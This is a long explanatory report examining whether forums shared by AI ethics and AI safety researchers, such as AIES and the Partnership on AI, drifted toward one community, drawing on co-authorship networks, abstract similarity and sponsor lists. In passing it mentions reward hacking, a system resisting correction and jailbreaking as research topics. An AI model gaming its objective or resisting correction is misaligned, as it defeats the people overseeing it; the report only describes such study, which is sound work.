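# Why Forums Shared by AI Ethics and AI Safety Researchers Drifted Toward One Community

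## What were the mixed forums, and what would count as drift?

AI ethics and AI safety both study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on the social effects of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and accountability. AI safety covers research on making AI systems reliable and controllable, including work on catastrophes and on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects). Since 2016, several membership bodies, conferences and summits have set out to include people from both fields. It is hard to tell whether these mixed forums then drifted toward one field, because the fields themselves changed size over the same years.

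### Two communities with a blurred edge

A researcher in AI ethics typically asks who is harmed when a hospital, an employer or a police force relies on an automated system. A safety researcher is more likely to ask whether people can keep a very capable system doing what they intended. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety question to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned that worry into engineering problems, including reward hacking (a system earns a high score without doing the task) and the oversight of systems too complex for people to check by hand. AI ethics draws on critical theory, science and technology studies, and applied ethics. When a system fails, safety researchers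 often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and historical inequities behind the system and ask whose objective it was.

The methods differ too, though they overlap. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 38% of the safety papers analysed the internal workings of models, compared with 2% of the ethics papers. Studies of people appeared in 1% of safety papers and roughly 10% of ethics papers, and audits appeared in 0.4% of safety papers and 4.9% of ethics papers. Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and reads these gaps as a failing of safety research. But most papers in both fields rely on automated metrics, 94% in safety and 69% in ethics.

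Many people work in both AI ethics and AI safety. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) calls the difference mostly one of emphasis; Häggström is a mathematician who places his own work largely on the safety side. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) goes further and calls the opposition a false binary. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 papers and found that both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller count 51% of the authors with at least two relevant papers as "mixed". That count is generous because it relies on keywords, and a single term from the other field's list moves an author out of the "pure" category. Their co-authorship data show much more division. Most AI researchers belong to neither community,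 and Silva's procedure confirmed only 9% of the papers as ethics or safety work.

### Why organisers wanted one room

The people who built the early forums had several motives, and parity between the two communities was not a prominent one. Some of the pressure came from the safety side. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) recalls that researchers worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, hoping to make their concern respectable by linking it to ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes. This is one participant's memory, but it fits the breadth of the agendas that followed.

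Academic organisers gave a different reason. In the first call for papers for their conference on AI, ethics and society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Association for Computing Machinery (AAAI/ACM) named value alignment, data handling and bias, regulation and lost jobs as concerns of the same kind. They said no single discipline could deal with these concerns, and asked for philosophers, lawyers, economists and historians as well as computer scientists. Companies wanted best practices and a better-informed public, as DeepMind (2016) said when it and its fellow founders announced the Partnership on AI. Social researchers hoped to bring evidence into a debate they thought had too little of it. Data & Society (2017), a research institute in New York, complained of "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" when it joined the Partnership.

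Researchers also disagreed about which AI deserved attention. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) uses a distinction from Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, between "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI. Some presentists called the futurists' concerns overblown and a distraction, and some futurists replied that their problems were far larger than anything near-term. The most practical of the later proposals to reconcile the two camps came from Stix and Maas (2021). In *Bridging the Gap*, they borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about fundamentals back the same policy, each for their own reasons. A mixed forum built on that model could succeed even if its members stayed as divided as before.

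### The forums

Amazon, DeepMind and its parent Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 as a body for research and best practice. The founding press release, reproduced in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. In 2017 the Partnership added Apple and six non-profit directors to reach that balance. The founders sought a balance between companies and other members, not between ethics and safety.

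The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans in February 2018 and sold out with over 300 registrations, according to the organisers' retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). The programme listed an hour on value alignment followed by an hour on bias and fairness, in the same room and under the same chair (AAAI/ACM, 2018). The sponsors included IBM, DeepMind's ethics unit, and two non-profits concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

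The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) also began in 2018, but its founders built it around fairness, so it serves here as a comparison. If AIES and FAccT changed in the same way, the cause was probably something other than AIES's mixed design.

Government summits came later, starting with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continuing in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The summits fit the label of mixed forum least well, because each host government picks the guests and the theme, and a new host can change both at once.

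The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the newest of the forums and the only one with both fields in its name. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Roytburg and Miller, writing for IASEAI's own audience, praise it as an act of unification but add that its call for papers still tends to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks.

### A measure of drift

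Drift means a change over time in one community's share of a forum's participants, agenda or output, compared with its share of the people who could have taken part. Those people are the eligible pool. To measure drift, take the community's share of the forum, subtract its share of the pool, and compare the result at two dates:

drift = (later forum share − later pool share) − (earlier forum share − earlier pool share)

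In an invented forum, safety researchers make up 40% of participants at the first date and 20% at the second, a raw fall of 20 points. Over the same years, their share of the pool rises from 30% to 45%. They go from 10 points above their share of the pool to 25 points below it, a relative fall of 35 points. If their share of the pool had instead dropped from 30% to 10%, the same raw fall would not count as drift, because the forum would only have followed the change in the pool.

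The pool matters this much in practice because its makeup has changed substantially. Silva counts 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers in 2020, and 1,282 and 1,213 in 2025, so safety's share of the two fields' combined papers rose from about 10% to 51%. Relative to this pool, a conference that accepted the same mix in both years would have drifted about 42 points toward ethics without changing its policy.

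Raw and relative figures can even move in opposite directions. Silva's ten conferences include three devoted to ethics and society (AIES, FAccT and EAAMO, a smaller meeting on equity and access). Silva's counts imply that safety papers made up about 3% of the ethics and safety papers at those three in 2020–2024 and about 7% in 2025. Across all ten conferences, safety's share rose much more, from 23% to 51%. Safety's share at the three ethics conferences therefore went from about 20 points below the overall share to about 45 points below, a relative drift of about 25 points away from safety. These figures combine the three conferences, so they don't show how much of the drift happened at AIES.

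These numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests, partly because they depend on how safety is defined, so a drift of a few percentage points means very little. Silva defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems, and excluded general robustness work. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness as safety. Of the papers they labelled safety that Silva could match, Silva's model classified only 27% as safety. Over 2020–2025, safety's share of the two fields was 34% by Silva's count and 49% by Roytburg and Miller's, excluding their mixed papers, although the two counts did not cover identical sets of conferences.

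Counting conference papers is also an imperfect way to count researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that much of its newest work circulates as preprints and blog posts. Some of the steep rise after 2020 may therefore come from safety researchers starting to submit work they would earlier have posted online. If so, the group of researchers changed less than the papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data also cannot be used to determine what happened at AIES, because their ethics collection includes everything published at AIES and FAccT, so every AIES paper counts as ethics whatever its topic.

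The problem is more basic for the Partnership and the summits, because their pools are made up of organisations, officials and invited experts, and conference papers are a poor guide to those. The evidence has to come from membership lists, agendas and final documents, which support a judgement about the direction of drift much better than a figure in points.

### Participants, agenda and output

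A forum's participants, agenda and output can each drift, and they need not drift together. The participants are the people who attend, speak, review papers or sit on the board. The agenda is what the organisers invite and schedule, and the output is the papers, guidelines and declarations the forum produces.

At the first AIES, in 2018, AI safety was more prominent in the programme committee and call for papers than in the papers themselves. The committee included Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, both known for safety work, and philosophers such as Shannon Vallor. The call for papers covered fairness and transparency as well as "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI". But of the four papers in the value-alignment session, only Ryan Carey's, on conditions under which a system might resist correction, has a title that plainly belongs to the safety tradition. The others dealt with choosing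 norms, with preferences and ethical principles, and with robots that navigate politely around people. The public panel had a similar mismatch, since its subtitle promised a discussion of superhuman intelligence but its description covered only bias, regulation and jobs. Comparing the 2018 call for papers with a later year's proceedings would therefore exaggerate the drift toward ethics, because part of the difference already existed in 2018. A fair measure would compare calls with calls and proceedings with proceedings.

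One of the Partnership on AI's seven founding themes was "Safety-Critical AI". The Partnership's description of that theme covered health care, transport, needless deaths and systems that people can trust, but not existential risk. In 2017, Xconomy reported in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* that several of the themes were close to the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had agreed at a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute. The safety community seems to have had some influence on the Partnership's vocabulary, but existential risk was never an evident part of its programme, so the topic's absence from later work would not count as drift.

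Each community's share of a forum doesn't show whether the two communities engage with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but run parallel sessions and talk past each other. A forum like that could stay evenly balanced for years without serving the purpose of a mixed forum.

### What could have happened, and why

A forum can have one of four outcomes. It can drift toward ethics or toward safety, which the measure detects directly. It can drift toward the priorities of its sponsors or of governments, so that topics neither community chose, such as investment or national competitiveness, displace both. A count of ethics against safety alone would miss this. Or it may show no drift, either because it changed only as much as its pool did or because the change is so small that it disappears under a different definition of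 safety.

Five explanations might account for whatever drift there is:

- Philanthropic funders paid for the forums and the research around them, and their concerns may have decided which community found a welcome.
- Corporate members and sponsors may have steered forums toward subjects that companies could discuss comfortably.
- Civil-society organisations left, as the digital-rights group Access Now left the Partnership in 2020, and those who stayed may have had less reason to raise the subjects that the leavers cared about.
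- Researchers send their work where it earns them credit and informed reviewers, so each community may have sorted itself into different venues without anyone intending it.
- The politics of existential risk after 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, may have turned a difference of emphasis into a choice of sides.

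## How separate are the two research communities?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly write papers with people from their own field, but a large share of the more active ones do some work in both. If the two communities were already far apart, a mixed forum that sorted into camps may only have reflected that division. If they overlap heavily, the sorting needs some other explanation, such as who funded the forum or who walked out of it. Two large studies examine how separate the fields are, one by looking at who writes with whom and the other by looking at what each field writes.

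### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues: four for machine learning, five for language processing, and three for ethics and trustworthy AI, including AIES and FAccT. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms drawn from surveys of each field. In a hand-labelled test, the search found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. So they had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matches and keep only papers mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442. Two human annotators each agreed with more than 90% of the model's decisions in a sample of 120.

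Keywords, not the language model, then decided which field a paper belonged to:

score = safety terms found ÷ (safety terms found + ethics terms found)

Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as "pure" safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it scored anything in between. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then left out authors with only one paper, so their author network covers 4,564 of 20,690 people.

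Their main measure is homophily, the share of links in a co-authorship network that join people of the same community. Two people are linked if they have written a paper together. For example, a network might have three safety authors and three ethics authors. If everyone has written with everyone else in their own group, that makes six links, and if one safety author has also written with one ethics author, that makes a seventh. Six of the seven links are within a community, so homophily is about 86%.

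That figure means little without a baseline, because some links would fall inside a community by chance. A null model provides one. The researcher keeps the links fixed, reassigns the community labels at random many times, and recalculates homophily each time. In the invented network, random labels give 40% on average. But two of the 20 possible ways to assign the labels (the real one and the same split with the labels swapped) reach 86%, so chance alone would produce that result one time in ten. Chance is much less likely to produce such a high figure in a network of thousands of authors.

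Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Neither of their null models produced figures close to these. One shuffled the labels as above, and the other kept each author's number of links but redrew who was linked to whom.

The three percentages are exactly consistent with each other if the network contains only safety authors and ethics authors. In that case, out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. About 83 links therefore stay inside a field, compared with about 51 if links formed regardless of field, so the division is real and fairly large.

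The labelling rules sort authors into pure safety, pure ethics, and both. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would need to contain only safety terms and only ethics terms at once. The 17 crossing links must therefore involve people who had worked in both fields and whom Roytburg and Miller somehow assigned to one side, though they describe no such step. This makes their reading of the 83.1% as collaboration among people "exclusively focused" on one field too strong.

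The measure is also partly circular. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper counts toward both of their labels. For someone with only two papers, the shared one determines much of the label. Co-authors will therefore tend to have similar labels even if they chose each other without regard to safety or ethics. Shuffling labels among authors removes this similarity from the baseline, which makes the baseline too easy to beat. A stricter test would shuffle labels among papers and then recompute each author's label. The division might well survive that test, but probably by a smaller margin.

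### The large group in the middle

Roytburg and Miller label 2,328 active authors (51%) as mixed, compared with 1,233 as pure safety and 1,003 as pure ethics. These figures are hard to reconcile with two isolated communities connected by only a few people.

Some of the mixing is an accident of wording. The safety list includes ordinary research terms such as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper that validates a questionnaire can match a safety term. The safety list also includes "AI transparency", while the ethics list includes "transparency", so a paper that uses the longer phrase would match both. Prolific authors have more chances to match a term by accident. Since 9.5% of the papers are mixed, someone with five papers drawn at random would have about a 39% chance of at least one mixed paper. This helps explain why the mixed share is only 18% when authors with a single paper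 are included.

Even if half of the mixed labels were accidents, about a quarter of the active authors would still have worked in both fields. The network of papers, in which two papers are linked if they share an author, also shows overlap. Homophily falls to 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links that involve a safety paper lead to another safety paper, while the rest lead to ethics papers. Many people who write a safety paper therefore also write an ethics one, at least under the generous keyword definition of safety.

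### How far apart are they?

Roytburg and Miller also counted steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are two steps apart. The table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
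| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five steps. If the field labels were assigned at random on the same network, the figure would be 21.5%, and Roytburg and Miller conclude from this gap that something impedes collaboration between the fields. But pairs within one field also fall below that baseline, averaging 19.3%, and pairs of ethics authors are connected even less often than cross-field pairs, at 15.0%. By the same reasoning, ethics researchers would face a bigger barrier among themselves than with safety researchers.

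A more likely explanation is that the baseline is too high. Random shuffling assigns "safety" and "ethics" labels to mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and so more co-authors. Pure authors of both kinds are nearer the edge of the network. Comparing with pairs inside the two fields avoids this problem and gives a gap of 2.4 percentage points at five steps. At seven steps the gap is 1.0 point and no longer statistically significant. The two communities are slightly farther apart than they would be without a division, and much of the distance comes from ethics research being scattered.

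### Do a few people hold the fields together?

The claim that the connection between the fields is fragile rests on a third measure. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people.

With shuffled labels, the top 1% still carried 52.9%, so the labels account for about five of the 58 points, a statistically significant but small difference. The rest comes from the structure of the network, in which a few prolific authors link almost any two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 50 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 1% dropped to 13.2% with the real labels and 14.1% with shuffled labels. After 100 removals, it was zero in both cases. AI research as a whole depends on its best-connected authors, so the drop is weak evidence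 about the boundary between safety and ethics in particular.

The abstract makes the links between the two fields sound more fragile than the data suggest. It attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to "just 5% of papers", and the wording is unchanged in the version that Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026. But the table with the matching result counts authors. The top 5% of authors, some 228 people, carried 88.1% of the shortest chains, compared with 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. If 5% of papers did all the bridging, cross-field work would hardly exist outside them. It is much less surprising that a few hundred busy people are at the centre of a co-authorship network.

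When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. This supports the idea that individual researchers connect the two communities. Those with the most co-authors are the most likely to collaborate across communities, so a forum that lost them would lose more of these collaborations than their number suggests.

### Are the two fields writing about the same things?

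Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared texts instead of co-authors. Their March 2026 version used 3,550 papers, and a later revision uses 3,555. The ethics collection contains all 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they took the other 1,780 from an earlier collection of reviewed safety papers and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints.

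To measure text similarity, they used a language model to turn the title and abstract of each paper into a list of numbers, so that papers about similar things get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists then says how alike they are, with 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists with nothing in common. A toy version can use two word counts. Suppose an ethics abstract contains four words about fairness and one about control, written (4, 1). An early safety abstract with no fairness words and five control words is (0, 5), and the similarity is

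(4 × 0 + 1 × 5) ÷ (√17 × 5) ≈ 0.24

A later safety abstract with three fairness words and four control words, (3, 4), has a similarity of about 0.78 to the same ethics abstract. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh averaged this similarity over the pairs of safety and ethics papers in each year.

The March 2026 version reported that the average had risen over the years, with safety papers moving toward ethics papers more than the reverse. It noted that AI writing tools may have contributed, since abstracts polished with the same tools sound more alike whatever their subject. The revision's main text still describes the measurement but no longer reports the trend, so this result deserves less weight than the rest of the study.

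There are other reasons to interpret the similarity between the two collections cautiously. Both fields now write about large language models, which makes their papers more similar even when their research questions differ. The ethics collection also includes every safety paper that AIES or FAccT accepted. If AIES had accepted more safety papers over time, the two collections would have grown more alike even if no researcher had changed topic.

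Silva's results are also evidence against reading the trend as a change of priorities. In that study, 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers include at least one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups. The safety share rose only from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. Silva's definition of safety is narrower than Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's, so both results could be right. Safety papers may have come to resemble ethics papers in subject and vocabulary while still rarely mentioning harm to people or social groups.

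The overlap in research problems is easier to establish than the trend. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks and remedies in each paper by hand and found that both fields worry about opaque models, but in different ways. Ethics researchers usually ask whether the person affected can use an explanation of a model's output, while safety researchers ask whether an engineer can use it to monitor or control the model. Both fields also try to work out what people value and build those values into systems. AIES and FAccT papers now also cover jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards, which used to be more typical of safety research.

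Text similarity can rise without any change in homophily, because researchers can take up the same topics without changing co-authors. If a safety laboratory and a group of fairness researchers both start to study how chatbots refuse requests, their abstracts will share many words, but the engineers and the sociologists will each still write with their own colleagues. One group may even reinvent a concept from the other without citing it, a risk that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh raise.

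The studies also treat time differently. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years into a single network, so their 83.1% figure doesn't show whether co-authorship became more or less divided between 2020 and 2025. It is consistent with either converging topics or a slow increase in joint work.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also asked how each paper treats the other field, and they distinguish four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, writers try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they don't address the other side's positions. In compartmentalized coexistence, they acknowledge the other field but pursue a separate agenda. In critical bridging, they set out the disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together.

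To count the modes, they had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score reflects how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and the integration score reflects how far it combines the concerns of both fields. They treated scores below 3 as low. The counts exclude 19 papers whose full text was not available online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
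|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The finding that 95.4% of papers fall into disengagement is easy to misread. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they count any paper that doesn't discuss the other field. A technical paper on noisy data has no particular reason to mention algorithmic discrimination, and most research papers don't discuss most neighbouring fields.

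Open hostility is rare in the published papers. Of more than 1,700 ethics papers, 26 reject the safety field's framing outright, for example by arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers reject the ethics field's framing about a quarter as often. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety (40% against 25%), usually in passing.

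These counts are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores, their agreement with it was only moderate at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements, so the higher figures are not an independent check. They re-read only 100 of the papers that the model had called disengaged. If the model was wrong about 3% of all the papers it called disengaged, about 100 more papers would belong in the other modes, in addition to the 163 already there.

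Papers that bridge the two communities tend to focus on the values a system should follow. About 31% of them deal with moral reasoning as a remedy and 25% with reward modelling, a method for teaching a system what people prefer, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. None of the 59 bridging papers works on robustness against attacks, which is the subject of 20% of disengaged papers. Bridging papers also name discrimination as a risk more often than other papers do but contribute fewer methods for reducing it, although the second difference is not statistically significant. Researchers at a mixed forum can therefore expect a lively session on whose values a system should follow, but they will have more difficulty finding joint work on the engineering.

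"Compartmentalized coexistence" first described venues, but the scores apply to papers. A paper counts as coexistence if it joins the concerns of both fields without discussing the other field's positions. A conference could be full of parallel sessions and accept no papers of that kind, so the 72 papers don't show whether AIES or any other forum is compartmentalized.

### What about a single forum?

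Both studies describe research communities in general rather than following one forum over time. Roytburg and Miller combine AIES with eleven other venues, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count all AIES papers as ethics. Co-authorship and abstracts also can't show who talked to whom at a meeting, who stopped attending, or why.

No published study appears to track the balance between safety and ethics research at a single mixed forum year by year. The closest is *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), about a conference that was never meant to be mixed. Laufer, Jain and colleagues used software that groups words by how often they appear together to estimate the topics of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021. Fairness and machine learning dominated, and accountability became more common. The researchers worried that quantitative fairness research was crowding out policy and governance, which is a debate within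 AI ethics. Their data also end before the steepest growth in safety research. Silva counted 160 safety papers across ten conferences in 2023 and 580 in 2024.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) does include AIES, again for 2018 to 2021. It classifies AIES and FAccT papers as concrete or abstract. The concrete share rose from 41% to 59%, and it was higher at FAccT than at AIES. This change can't be attributed to either community, because abstract papers include philosophical work on fairness as well as speculation about future systems.

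Most of the data for a proper count exists. Silva's labels cover 767 AIES papers from 2020 to 2025, although the published yearly figures combine AIES with other conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their annotated data, in which AIES papers can have risk categories from the safety list as well as the ethics list. Counting the AIES papers with safety categories in each year since 2018 would give a first measure of that forum's agenda, though a provisional one, because a single author assigned the categories and nobody has checked them independently.

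## Did philanthropic funders decide which community a forum served?

Philanthropic funders probably did not decide which community AIES served, although they may have shaped the pool of researchers it drew from. Two non-profits concerned with existential risk sponsored the conference in 2018 and 2019 and had stopped by 2024. But the organisers were already describing the conference's subject differently in 2019, while both were still sponsors, and no ethics foundation appears among the later sponsors. A public-interest foundation helped pay the Partnership on AI's running costs while the Partnership took up safety topics.

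### Two streams of philanthropy

AI safety philanthropy began with a few wealthy donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders in the field's early years. Tallinn later provided most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the field's largest institutional funder. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns and makes grants, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports university groups that study existential risk.

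Most of the money for ethics and public-interest work came from foundations with much broader missions, such as MacArthur, Ford and the Omidyar Network. They have often acted together. Omidyar helped fund the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund in 2017, and all three joined a collective pledge in November 2023 and the Humanity AI coalition in 2025.

A funding stream's influence on a forum depends on how much of the money reaches the forum and by what route, so the stream's total size is a poor guide. A public-interest pledge can pay for lawsuits and journalism as well as research, and a safety grant can pay for salaries at a laboratory whose staff never attend a shared forum.

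### How a grant can move a forum

The simplest way for a funder to get involved in a forum is to sponsor it. In 2019, the sponsors of We Robot, a conference on robotics law and policy, included the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, along with Microsoft, Intel and Google X, according to We Robot's *Sponsors* (2019). Sponsorship helps keep a conference going, but it need not affect who speaks there.

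Travel money has a more direct effect on who takes part. In 2022, EAAMO, the conference on equity and access, had support from the MacArthur Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and a network of universities for public-interest technology. The money paid for student travel from the Global South, fee waivers and speakers' honoraria, according to the organisers' report in AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2023). More than 140 people from over 13 countries came in person. The organisers called the support "essential" for bringing in under-represented groups, though they were thanking their funders and so had a reason to overstate its importance.

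A grant for staff and running costs can affect a forum all year. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* reports $2.6 million for the Partnership on AI since 2017, for general operating support and event management. Spread evenly over seven years, that would be about $370,000 a year. The Partnership also received money from its corporate members. General operating support gives the recipient more freedom than a grant for a named project, but a forum that depends on it may still avoid subjects it expects the funder to dislike.

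Funders can also pay for research that is later submitted to the forum. This route is slow, and the forum's sponsor list doesn't show it. At AIES in 2019, Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, gave an invited talk on how to specify what an AI system should aim for. Her Berkeley colleague Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both talks with "AI alignment" in their titles. Berkeley houses the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group that BERI has supported. BERI could therefore affect the conference through both its sponsorship and the research it helped support, and the research may have mattered more.

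Finally, a funder can change who attends one forum by paying for a rival event. Foundation support for EAAMO could have affected AIES in this way. If EAAMO attracted fairness researchers who would otherwise have gone to AIES, the funding would have increased the share of safety researchers at AIES.

### MacArthur and the Partnership on AI

MacArthur's account describes the Partnership working on safety, which one would not expect if public-interest funders had steered it toward their own concerns. MacArthur uses it to promote the Partnership's guidance on the safe deployment of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, says in the account that she wants the guidance to become "a benchmark for AI safety". The organisations involved included Anthropic and Google as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies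 the social effects of AI.

This is limited evidence about drift, because MacArthur uses "safety" broadly. The dangers it mentions are misinformation, lost jobs and crime. The guidance could therefore serve both communities, and a public-interest foundation would have had little reason to object to it. MacArthur wrote the account to present its grantee's achievements, so it doesn't show what the foundation asked for in private or which proposals the Partnership dropped.

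### Who sponsored AIES?

Sponsorship is easiest to document for the first two conferences, where BERI and FLI were two of the six sponsors listed in AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) and two of the ten in its *Program Guide* (2019). Neither is among the sponsors for 2024 in the organisers' report, published in AI Matters' *Conference Reports* (2025), or among those that IE University (2025), the host in Madrid, named for 2025. AIES (2026) lists only Google and IBM for the October 2026 conference in Malmö, but it may still add others.

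| Conference | Safety non-profits | Companies | Other sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERI, FLI | DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM Research AI, PricewaterhouseCoopers | Tulane University |
| 2019 | BERI, FLI | Amazon, DeepMind Ethics & Society, Facebook, Google, IBM Research, PricewaterhouseCoopers | National Science Foundation, Partnership on AI |
| 2024 | None | eBay, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Salesforce, Sony AI | ACM's special interest group on AI and the National Science Foundation, for the student track |
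| 2025 | None | AE Studio, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Lenovo | *Artificial Intelligence Journal*, ACM's special interest group on AI, National Science Foundation |
| 2026, before the conference | None | Google, IBM | None |

BERI and FLI therefore stopped sponsoring AIES sometime between January 2019 and October 2024. The sponsor lists for the four conferences in between would narrow down the date, but they would not show whether the funders declined to renew or the organisers stopped asking.

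Safety philanthropy also became less prominent before it disappeared. BERI and FLI fell from a third of the named sponsors in 2018 to a fifth in 2019, because large companies and a public research agency had joined. The 2025 list does have a safety connection in AE Studio, a software company that also does research on AI alignment but is not a philanthropic funder.

None of these sponsor lists includes MacArthur, Ford or Omidyar. Their closest connection to AIES is the Partnership on AI, a 2019 sponsor that MacArthur was funding. The foundations' absence is hard to reconcile with the simplest funding explanation, that ethics foundations outbid safety funders for the conference. If sponsors changed AIES after 2019, the companies are more likely to have done so than the foundations.

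### Small sums for practical purposes

Sponsoring AIES is cheap by the standards of either funding stream. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* (2025) offered four levels, at $30,000, $20,000, $10,000 and $5,000. Sponsors received public acknowledgement and some free registrations, and those at the top two levels also got a promotional table. The offer included no role in choosing papers or speakers. At 2025 prices, the two sponsors listed for 2026 would pay a total of $30,000, and MacArthur's support for the Partnership would cover about 87 top-level sponsorships.

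The AIES organisers thank sponsors in both *Sponsors* (2021) and the *Program Guide* (2023) for helping to pay for doctoral students, invited speakers and social events, and for making registration cheaper. Support for students and speakers could change the mix of participants, but only if the organisers chose those people with the sponsors' interests in mind.

The student programme gives a partial check on this. In 2018 the organisers accepted 20 of 65 applicants and gave each free registration and a travel grant. The students' posters included one by Lily Hu on justice, one by Sarah Tan on detecting bias and one by Colin Garvey on reducing AI risk through democratic governance. The conference clearly supported students working on ethics while safety funders were among its backers, although the programme doesn't show which sponsor's money went to which student. By 2024, the money for students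 came from the National Science Foundation and ACM's special interest group on AI, which are outside both philanthropic streams.

Sponsors would have found it harder to influence the choice of papers as the conference grew. The first conference had 162 submissions and a programme committee of 44, according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2025). In 2025, 690 committee members handled 748 papers and accepted 238. A sponsor could hardly have influenced several hundred reviewers, though it could still influence the choice of an invited speaker or a panel topic, which a few organisers decide.

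These prices apply to the recent conferences. The early programme guides name BERI and FLI without giving amounts, so one of them may have covered a much larger share of a smaller budget. Losing that support could have mattered more to a new conference with about 60 papers than the 2025 prices suggest.

### Did the money or the programme change first?

If the loss of safety money changed AIES, the loss should have come before the change. The calls for papers allow a rough test, because organisers write them months before they know which papers will arrive. The call for the January 2019 conference, which the University of Pennsylvania (2018) circulated in October 2018, listed value alignment first among its concerns, then "safety and security". A year later, AIES's *Call for Papers* (2019) listed privacy first and kept safety and security second. Surveillance, inequality, personal agency and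 power relations were new near the top of the list.

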